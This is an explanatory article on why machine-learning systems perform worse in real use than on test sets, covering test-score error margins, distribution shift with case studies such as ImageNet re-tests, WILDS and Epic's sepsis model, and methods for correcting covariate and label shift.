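# Why AI trained on data does worse in the real world than in tests: data shift and adversarial attack

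## What does a good test score promise, and what does it leave out?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most current AI uses machine learning, from software that analyzes X-rays to the language models behind chatbots. Developers usually test such a system by holding back part of their data, running the finished system on it and reporting how often its answers are right. The system often does worse in actual use. Sometimes the cases it receives differ from the ones its developers collected, and sometimes a person deliberately alters an input to make it fail. Both problems stem from an assumption behind the test score.

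### Learning from examples

To build a spam filter, developers collect thousands of e-mails, and people mark each one as spam or legitimate. In what follows, x is an input (here an e-mail), y is the correct answer, and h is a rule that turns any input into an answer. Learning means selecting, from a large set of candidate rules, one that does well on the examples. Practitioners call the selected rule a model.

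A loss function, ℓ(h(x), y), measures how bad the prediction h(x) is when the correct answer is y. The simplest version gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but a loss function can also penalize some mistakes more than others. In a fire alarm example from *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025), a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, while a false alarm costs a 2,000-kroner visit from the fire brigade.

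Now suppose that all the e-mails come from one fixed source, P, which produces each combination of e-mail and correct answer with a certain probability. P is the training distribution. The risk of a rule is its expected loss on a fresh case from P:

R(h, P) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the long-run error rate, and one minus the risk is the model's true accuracy. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody has P, only a sample of n cases from it. Training therefore minimises the average loss on the sample:

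(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This average is a poor guide to the risk, because the procedure picked the rule to fit the same examples. Seldin gives the example of a hopeless task, predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. Suppose there are 2n students and the sample is n random draws from them. A rule that memorises the sample has zero training error. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and the rule can only guess for the others, so it will be wrong about them half the time and its risk is at least 25%.

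The remedy is to split the data before training, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the field's "one simple trick". Developers fit the model on a training set and score it on a separate test set. Because the model was fitted without the test cases, they can stand in for future cases drawn from P, and the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

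A test score stays unbiased only if the test data doesn't influence training in any way. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia call this the golden rule of machine learning. The rule is easy to break without noticing. For example, a team might test one method, dislike the result, then train a neural network and keep it because it scores better on the same test set. The team has now used the test set to choose between methods, so the neural network's score is probably a little too high. Careful developers make such choices on a separate validation set and don't use the test set until the end.

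### How far off can the score be?

Even an honest test score depends on which cases happened to land in the test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the resulting error. If the n test cases are independent draws from P and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the chance that the average test loss misses the risk by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Set that chance equal to δ and solve for ε:

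ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so ln(2/δ) is ln(40), or about 3.69. With 10,000 test cases, dividing by 2n, or 20,000, gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136. If a spam filter gets 94% of 10,000 test e-mails right, its true accuracy lies within about 1.4 points of that, between 92.6% and 95.4%. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that across many test sets drawn in the same way, at most one in twenty would give an interval that misses the true accuracy. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the 95% margin as roughly 1.358/√n, so the margin grows to 4.3 points with 1,000 cases and 13.6 points with 100.

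The formula doesn't depend on the kind of model, its size or how it reaches its answers, and this generality makes the bound conservative. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that the bound is extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the usual normal approximation with 10,000 cases gives a margin of only about 0.2 percentage points.

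The margin of error can be too narrow if the test cases aren't independent. If the 10,000 test images come from only 100 patients, and each patient's images are nearly identical, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 10,000, and the correct margin is closer to 14 percentage points than to 1.4.

The other is selection. When developers compare M models on one test set, the interval has to hold for all of them at once, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2M/δ). With 10,000 cases, comparing a thousand models widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.3, and comparing a million widens it to 3.0. The margin grows slowly, but the calculation assumes that nobody used earlier test results to design later models. Researchers who share a public test set, or benchmark, do use them this way. They have good reason to, since according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new method now largely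 depends on its beating the best existing score. Seldin considers many popular public datasets heavily overfitted, meaning that the leading models suit the cases in those datasets better than they suit P.

Reusing test sets is a real hazard, but on some image recognition tasks it did less damage than the theory allows for. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers collected new test sets for old tasks, the newer models that led on the old test also did better on the new one, although their designers had had more time to adapt to the old one. On a new test set for MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, researchers observed no overfitting.

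### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the simplest score, but it is too simple for many purposes. Medical models usually produce a probability, and a doctor acts when it passes some threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through 32 performance measures using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A made-up example with five patients is enough to separate the main ideas. A model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two women with malignant tumours, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05 to three women with benign ones.

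If surgeons perform the more extensive operation whenever the probability is at least 50%, the model puts three of the five women in the right group, an accuracy of 60%. It misses one cancer and causes one unnecessary major operation. But a commonly recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which treats the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour as nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. At 10%, the model catches both cancers and causes two unnecessary major operations. Accuracy is still 60%, because it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight.

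AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The five women form six pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour. The model orders five of the pairs correctly, but in the sixth it gives the malignant tumour 0.4 and the benign one 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours, which means the model ordered 91% of about 200,000 pairs correctly.

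Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Of all the women who receive a probability of 20%, about one in five should turn out to have cancer. Five patients are too few to check that, but we can make a weaker check by comparing totals. The five probabilities add up to 2.15, which is close to the actual number of cancers, two. Van Calster and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which every probability from ADNEX is divided by 100. If we do the same here, the order of the patients does not change, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. At the 10% threshold, nobody has the extensive operation and both cancers go untreated, yet accuracy is again 60%. Only calibration reveals the fault, because the probabilities now add up to about 0.02 when two women have cancer.

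All three measures describe performance on cases (for AUROC, pairs of cases) from one distribution. When the cases change, one measure can get worse while another stays the same. For example, in a hospital where cancer is rarer, a model may still rank patients well but give probabilities that are too high.

### When the cases come from somewhere else

The margins above assume that all cases, in training and in use, are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". *train test split* (2025), a blog post, reports that the computer scientist Ben Recht distinguishes three kinds of error: statistical error, which comes from the test set being finite; adaptive error, which comes from looking at the test set too often; and contextual error, which arises because new data differ from the old. A larger test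 set reduces the statistical error, and a fresh one removes the adaptive error, but neither reduces the contextual error if both come from P.

Call the deployment distribution, the cases the system meets in use with their relative frequencies, Q. What users care about is R(h, Q), and the test estimated R(h, P). Suppose that 90% of the cases in use are like the test cases and 10% are of some new kind, N. Then

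R(h, Q) = 0.9 · R(h, P) + 0.1 · R(h, N).

A model with a true accuracy of 95% under P could have any accuracy from 85.5% to 95.5% under Q, depending on how accurate it is on the new kind of case. Testing it on another million cases from P would give a more precise estimate of its accuracy under P, but would not reduce the uncertainty about its accuracy on the new kind.

Data shift is any difference between the training and deployment distributions. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, defines it formally as a difference between the two datasets' joint distributions of inputs and answers. The inputs, the answers, or the relation between them may have changed. MIT Technology Review's *The way we train AI is fundamentally flawed* gives the example of a model that learned to spot disease in high-quality medical images but struggles with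 blurry or cropped pictures from a cheap camera in a busy clinic. A system can also cause the shift itself. Seldin notes that if a model predicts congestion on a link and a network operator reroutes traffic in response, the rerouting makes the prediction false.

Data shift is an average-case problem, since nobody picks the blurry pictures to mislead the model. The loss in use is still an average, but over Q instead of P. It may be large or negligible, and if Q contains more easy cases than P, the model will do better than its test score.

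An opponent changes the calculation. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model errs while a person would still judge it correctly. A spammer who respells a suspicious word until the message slips through the filter, though any reader still understands it, has made one. If A(x) is the set of alterations open to the attacker, the relevant quantity is no longer the average loss on x but the average of the worst loss within reach:

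E[ max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(h(x′), Y) ], with (x, Y) drawn from P.

This can be far higher than the ordinary risk. Suppose a spam filter is right on 99% of ordinary mail, but every spam message has at least one rewording that gets past it. The filter stops no spam from an attacker who can find those rewordings. A test on 10,000 ordinary e-mails would not reveal this, because the rewordings hardly ever occur in ordinary mail.

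Whether an attack is a form of data shift depends partly on definition. Groh counts adversarial inputs as a special case of data from outside the training distribution, which is formally correct because an attacked system receives inputs from a different Q. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) instead lists adversarial robustness and robustness to natural distribution shift as distinct technical senses of "robustness". The distinction is useful for measurement. A sample of a hospital's patients can show how well a model does there, because the patients don't change in response to the model's weaknesses. An attacker picks Q after studying the model, so a sample of past attacks may reveal little about the next one.

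Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre argue more generally in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022) that data-driven AI owes its success to finding statistical patterns in independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, such as repeated rolls of one die. They find it unsurprising that the systems can surpass people on such data when there is enough of it. But the systems often perform poorly when real-world data differ even slightly in distribution from the training data, and adversarial attacks exploit the same dependence on i.i.d. data. The researchers add that most real-world data do not fully satisfy the i.i.d. assumption.

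They are writing about how an injured person could prove that an AI system was at fault, and they rely on earlier research for the technical claim. Theorems support the part of the thesis about success on i.i.d. data, but none implies that models do poorly on other data. Without the i.i.d. assumption the guarantee no longer holds, though a model may still do well. Whether "slightly" and "often" are accurate depends on how real systems behave, which the following sections examine.

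## How far does performance fall when a system leaves the setting it was built in?

Researchers have measured the fall by rebuilding a well-known test set from scratch and running existing models on it, by testing models on data from hospitals or cameras left entirely out of training, and by tracking commercial software in use. The results range from almost no fall to performance little better than guessing. Part of a measured fall can come from harder cases or a different definition of the right answer, rather than from the model.

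### New pictures for an old test

ImageNet is a collection of photographs from Flickr, sorted into a thousand categories. For most of the 2010s, scores on it were the usual measure of progress in computer vision. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make a second test set just like the first. They took photographs from Flickr from a similar period and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched each category, under nearly the same instructions. The new test set had 10,000 images, ten per category.

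Every model did worse on it. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The researchers did the same for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. The best model there fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, but widely used older models lost about 8 points.

Chance can't explain falls of this size with 10,000 images. Overuse of the old test set doesn't explain them well either, since the newest models, which should then have lost the most, tended to lose slightly less. A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

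new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model with 70% on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 68.6%. Each extra point on the old test therefore went with slightly more than one extra point on the new one, and the models kept almost the same order. Recht and colleagues concede that overuse of the old test might have caused about the same drop for every model, which would also fit this pattern, but they think it more likely that the new pictures were harder.

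Recht and colleagues had some evidence for this from the way workers chose the pictures. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed, say, a particular breed of dog. The share of workers who selected an image is its selection frequency. From one pool of candidates, the researchers made three test sets, all with correct labels. The set that matched the original test's selection frequencies produced the falls given above, which averaged 11.8 points. On a set of images that at least 70% of workers had selected, the average fall was 3.2 points. On the most-selected images in each category, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The choice of which correctly labelled pictures to keep therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best network and the weakest one that came after AlexNet.

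The matching is also inexact. Some frequencies come from only ten workers, so an image can reach a given frequency by chance, and the matched set may be harder for models than its frequencies suggest. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, however, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, even on the images that models found most difficult.

Also in 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues took the opposite approach in *ObjectNet* and built a test from deliberately unusual photographs. A picture of a chair usually shows it upright, on a floor, from the front or side, and a model can use those cues. ObjectNet's photographs show objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The test has about 50,000 images in 313 categories, roughly 113 of which are also in ImageNet, according to the *ObjectNet* page of the benchmark directory Codesota. Performance was 40–45% lower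 than on other benchmarks.

This fall is much larger than the one Recht and colleagues measured, but the two tests measure different things. ObjectNet measures how far models depended on the usual views of objects. People seldom see chairs upside down in the bath, so it probably overstates the loss in everyday use. Its choice of objects is also biased. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that it contains only indoor objects that many people have and can move. Both results are for image classifiers of the 2010s, which later models have long since surpassed.

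### New hospitals and new cameras

In practice, the change is usually in location. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets whose training and test data differ as they would in real use, across hospitals, countries, users or years.

Koh and colleagues trained a model to decide whether the centre of a small square of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The squares came from 50 slides of tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Half had tumour at the centre, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training on three of the hospitals, the model was right on 93.2% of other squares from those three, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth, which they had picked because its slides looked the most different. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and earlier work suggests that this is the main source of variation.

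The system would probably score below 93.2% on new patients at the same three hospitals, because the squares in that test came from the same 30 slides as the training squares. The fall from 93.2% to 70.3% therefore combines the effects of a new hospital and new slides.

The other possible confusion is that the fifth hospital's slides might simply be harder to read. To separate the two effects, write h_P for a model trained in the old setting and h_Q for one trained in the same way in the new setting. With R for the error rate, as before,

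R(h_P, Q) − R(h_P, P) = [R(h_P, Q) − R(h_Q, Q)] + [R(h_Q, Q) − R(h_P, P)].

The left side is the rise in error found by a simple comparison. The first bracket is the part of that rise that comes from training the model in a different setting. The second is the part that comes from the new setting being harder, which would remain even if the model had been trained there. Koh and colleagues illustrate this added difficulty with software that counts heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Where farmers plant more densely, the heads overlap and any model will miss more of them.

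Developers seldom have enough data from the new setting to train h_Q properly, so Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least 11.9 points of the fall therefore came from having no training data from that hospital. The true figure is probably higher, because one slide is a small sample of the hospital's work.

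Some gaps in performance remain even when a model is trained on the group it is tested on. Koh and colleagues examined records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, where the task was to predict whether the person had one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training a model specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't help, which suggests that their records were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

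In the wildlife data in *WILDS*, the size of the fall depends heavily on the measure used. Ecologists leave cameras in the wild that take a picture when they sense heat or movement, and a model then names the animal. The dataset has about 203,000 photographs from 323 cameras. The model was right on 75.7% of new photographs from cameras in the training data and 71.6% of photographs from 48 other cameras, a fall of only four points, but its macro F1 score fell from 47.0 to 31.0. F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the model finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages this over all species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. About a third of the photographs show no animal at all, so a model can stay accurate overall by doing well on those and on a few common species, while losing most of its ability to recognise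 rare ones, which are often the ones that ecologists most need to count. Some of the fall in macro F1 may also be because the two sets of photographs don't contain exactly the same species.

In a 2026 *PLOS Biology* article, Thomas O'Shea-Wheller and Katie Murray argue that biology faces a "transferability crisis", using examples from species identification and diagnostic imaging. According to the University of Exeter's summary, *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, they say that models that work reliably where they were trained rarely do so in new locations, and that nobody should use benchmark scores to estimate general performance. The camera data fit their concern about rare species but hardly support "rarely" for overall accuracy.

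The advice about benchmarks also seems too strong. ImageNet scores overstated accuracy on new pictures by about 11 points but predicted almost perfectly which models would do best on them. Test scores don't always predict rankings this well. The tumour figures are averages over ten models trained identically except for their random starting points. Their scores varied about twice as much at the fifth hospital (a standard deviation of 6.4 points) as at the fourth (3.1 points), so a team choosing among them by their scores at the fourth could easily have picked a poor one for the fifth.

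These results don't show how common large falls in performance are, because Koh and colleagues wanted a benchmark for better training methods and kept only datasets with a large fall. They left out several cases where the data changed but performance barely changed, including object recognition in driving scenes from different locations and some of the changes they tried in Amazon and Yelp reviews.

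### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

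Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital and in 2021 reported an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged nearly one patient in five but still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. That may be so, but the main finding, the AUROC, doesn't depend on the threshold.

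The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole fall from about 0.8 to 0.63, because the Michigan team also changed the definition of sepsis. As Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. His team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition isn't the one that matters to patients.

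The timing matters because the model's inputs included signs of what doctors already suspected. A patient who has just received antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, so a model can get a good AUROC by detecting the antibiotics, but this tells the doctor nothing new. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. This fault lies in the design of the model and its original test, and would have existed even if the model had never been used outside the hospitals where Epic built it.

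Patients also differ between hospitals. When another team tested the model at nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). The two lowest figures came from the hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of patients, and the two highest from hospitals with 4–5%. A higher rate doesn't by itself lower the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without. A more likely reason is that the patients without sepsis at those hospitals are also very ill. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, and that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from their other symptoms. Much of this difference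 may belong in the second bracket of the equation above. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across all published tests of the model's first version.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model and changes meant to answer these criticisms. This version did about as well in use as in Epic's own tests, or better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, starting when each switched it on. Its AUROC was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 in the four systems, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's tests. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

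All four systems had adjusted the new version to their own past patients, so the study doesn't show how an unadjusted copy would perform. The alarm may also have seemed more accurate than it was, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, which an alert might prompt them to do. But they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

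Measured performance depends about as much on the scoring method as on the hospital. The figures above score each hospital stay as a whole. When Wong and colleagues instead scored every prediction on whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86. This is closer to the situation of a nurse on a ward, who has to decide whether to act on an alert when it appears. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

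The good results also leave out patients for whom the model had no reliable score. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour if the results of a common blood test aren't back, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before their results were back. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at one hospital system and 30% at another. The share depended partly on how fast each system could draw and process blood, so a hospital's routine affects how many patients the model can help.

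Emma Beede and colleagues found a similar problem in 2020 when they studied Google's screening for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics. Performance there depended on image quality and the clinics' workflow as well as the model. Koh and colleagues cite the study as one of several in which differences between sites reduced accuracy. A test on good photographs measures only how well the model grades them, but screening in a busy clinic also depends on the photographs staff manage to take.

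### When the ranking survives but the probabilities don't

Most of these medical figures are AUROCs, which measure how well a model ranks cases but not how well it is calibrated. Calibration can fail in a new hospital even where the ranking stays accurate.

*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for adult patients in primary care, with a full and a simplified version. Its developers tested both on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, 163 of whom had sepsis. Both ranked patients well, with a C-statistic (the same thing as AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) of 0.84 for the full version and 0.80 for the simplified one. But there were 1.5 times as many cases as the full version's probabilities implied, and 1.4 times as many for the simplified one. The full version's probabilities should add up to about 109 cases instead of 163, so a doctor who used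 them to decide whom to treat would have treated too few patients.

The model had moved from general practice to a hospital where more than a third of the patients had sepsis, so it isn't surprising that its probabilities were too low. The hospital's data also used an older definition of sepsis, which may have contributed. At a second Dutch hospital, with 1,340 patients and the newer definition, the model's ranking of patients was also weaker, with a C-statistic of 0.70.

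A hospital also can't adopt another's alert threshold just because the model has a good AUROC. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, although the model ranked patients fairly well in both places. These differences don't prove that the model is poorly calibrated, since sepsis patients at one hospital may be easier to recognise and so deserve higher scores.

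### How common are large falls?

Epic's sepsis tool gets most of the attention, but some of the company's other prediction tools transfer well. Patel and colleagues searched for every outside test of these tools published between 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and compared the results with Epic's own figures.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests | Outside studies |
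|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The first two tools lost almost no performance on average, but the deterioration tool's scores ranged from 0.63 among 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one surgical site.

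About half of the apparent fall in AUROC for end-of-life care, from 0.89 to 0.76, comes from two small studies of patients who are harder to rank. Those studies covered only cancer patients, 2,154 in all, and found AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third study covered 215,731 adults aged 65 or over and found 0.82. It's easier to rank a mixed group, in which some people are healthy and some are dying, than a group in which everyone is seriously ill. The statistical method that Patel and colleagues used gives studies nearly equal weight when their results disagree this much, so the two cancer studies lowered the average from 0.82 to 0.76 even though they had only 1% of the patients.

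*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of software that makes a diagnosis from medical images, all of which reported results on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms, over 80% did worse on the outside data, but only 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* If the change of hospital made no difference, only about half would have done worse by chance, so the 80% figure suggests a real effect. Among 77 imaging studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

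Some of the small falls may have nothing to do with the new hospital. When developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on the original hospital's data, the chosen version will score a little lower on any fresh data. Outside data can also be too easy. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes one case in which the outside test was a public collection of breast ultrasound images, which the reviewers found contained very straightforward examples.

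Publication can bias these figures in either direction. A team whose own model fails at another hospital has a reason not to publish, which would make the typical fall look smaller than it is. When an independent team tests a product that hundreds of hospitals already use, a failure is more newsworthy than a success, so the outside tests of Epic's tools may make the fall look larger than it is. Patel and colleagues included only tests published in peer-reviewed journals, and many hospitals install such tools without testing them.

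## In what ways can the data change, and which changes can be corrected?

Developers can sometimes correct a model for a new setting without any labelled cases (cases paired with their correct answers) from that setting. Whether this works depends on which part of the data distribution has changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and correct answer. It equals either of two products:

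P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y).

P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer y for a given input. P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x|y) is how often each input occurs among cases with the same answer.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested a model that predicts from US census records whether a person has public health insurance. Trained on records from 2010, it lost 6.4 points of accuracy on records from 2017. About 87% of that loss came from a change in the mix of people, so this was mostly covariate shift.

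In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms. This is probably close to what happened with the Dutch sepsis model, whose predicted probabilities were too low after it moved from general practice to a hospital.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on data from Californians to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and its accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower in Puerto Rico. They traced 89% of the drop to a change in P(y|x), meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of earning that much in the two places.

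The categories overlap, because label shift usually changes P(y|x) too. For example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic. But under label shift, anyone who knows the new P(y) can calculate the new P(y|x), while for other changes in P(y|x), knowing P(y) is not enough.

### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift, a developer can estimate the error in the new setting from old labelled cases. The risk under Q is a sum over all possible cases, and multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, y) turns it into an average over P:

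R(h, Q) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y) = Σ P(x, y) · [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] · ℓ(h(x), y).

Because P(y|x) and Q(y|x) are equal, they cancel in the bracket and leave the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). So

R(h, Q) = E[w(X) · ℓ(h(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's error by its group's share of the test data divided by its group's share of the training data. Liu and colleagues created an artificial shift by drawing 80% of the training data from Californians aged 25 or under and 20% from older ones, then reversing the proportions in the test data. A young person therefore has a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and an older person a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If a model is wrong about 10% of young people and 30% of older ones, its error is 14% on the training mix and 26% on the test mix. Weighting the training errors gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 10% + 0.2 × 4 × 30%, which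 is also 26%. Developers can use the same weights during training so that the model fits older people better.

Nobody knows P(x) and Q(x) exactly, but developers can estimate their ratio by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If they train it on equal numbers of each and it gives an input an 80% probability of being new, the weight for that input is about 0.8/0.2, or 4.

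Importance weighting cannot correct for kinds of input that are absent from the training data. If the old data include nobody over 70, P(x) is zero for those people, and the developer has no cases to give more weight. The method therefore requires that every input possible under Q is also possible under P, as *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states.

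Where cases are merely rare, their weights are large, and the result depends on a few of them. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If the age example has 1,000 people, 800 have a weight of 0.25 and 200 have a weight of 4. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 3,250, so the effective sample size is about 308. The earlier formula for test sets would then give a margin of error of about 7.7 points, up from 4.3.

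Reweighting reduces the effective sample size more when many features change at once. Suppose each feature shifts independently, and each shift alone divides the effective sample size by 1.2. Ten such features divide it by about 6, and fifty divide it by about 9,100, so 10,000 cases are worth roughly one. For this reason, *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* recommends selecting features before reweighting. However, dropping a feature that affects the answer may turn a covariate shift into a concept shift.

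Large weights also arise in ordinary research. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026) uses a related kind of weighting to compare students who did and didn't submit early coursework. One student had a weight of 38.6, and the effective sample size was about 510, compared with 1,820 actual students.

A large effective sample size doesn't mean the weights are right. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) simulates applying a clinical trial's results to a different population. As the overlap between the trial group and that population shrank, one method's effective sample size fell from 828 to 134. The effective sample size of a simpler method fell less, from 899 to 644, because its model didn't capture much of the shift, and its bias was four to seven times larger than the first method's.

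### When a disease becomes rarer

Suppose a test for a disease has 90% sensitivity (it is positive for 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it is negative for 90% of people who don't). Its developers try it on 1,000 people, half of whom are ill. It is positive for 450 of the ill people and 50 of the healthy ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 90%.

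Now a clinic uses the test on 1,000 people, of whom only 5% are ill. It is positive for 45 of the 50 ill people and 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Only 45 of the 140 positive results are right, a positive predictive value of 32%. The test is still 90% accurate, but a doctor who called everyone healthy would be right 95% of the time. A model that continues to give a 90% probability of disease after a positive result is badly calibrated for this clinic.

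Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Under label shift,

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds),

where the prior odds are the odds of disease before the test. After a positive result, the old odds were 9 to 1. The prior odds have gone from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 19, so the new odds are 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. With more than two possible answers, a developer multiplies each probability by Q(y)/P(y) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The model needs no retraining, provided that its probabilities were calibrated in the old setting.

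The clinic may not know that 5% of its patients are ill, but it can work this out from the share of positive results. If π is the unknown prevalence, that share is

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π.

With 14% of results positive, the prevalence π is 0.04/0.8, or 5%. If the clinic used 14% as its estimate, it would overestimate the prevalence almost threefold.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of answers. Using labelled cases from the old setting, developers record how often each combination of predicted and correct answer occurs. The resulting table, C, is a confusion matrix. They then run the model on unlabelled cases from the new setting and record the share of each prediction, μ. The unknown ratios w = Q(y)/P(y) satisfy

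μ = C · w, so w = C⁻¹ · μ.

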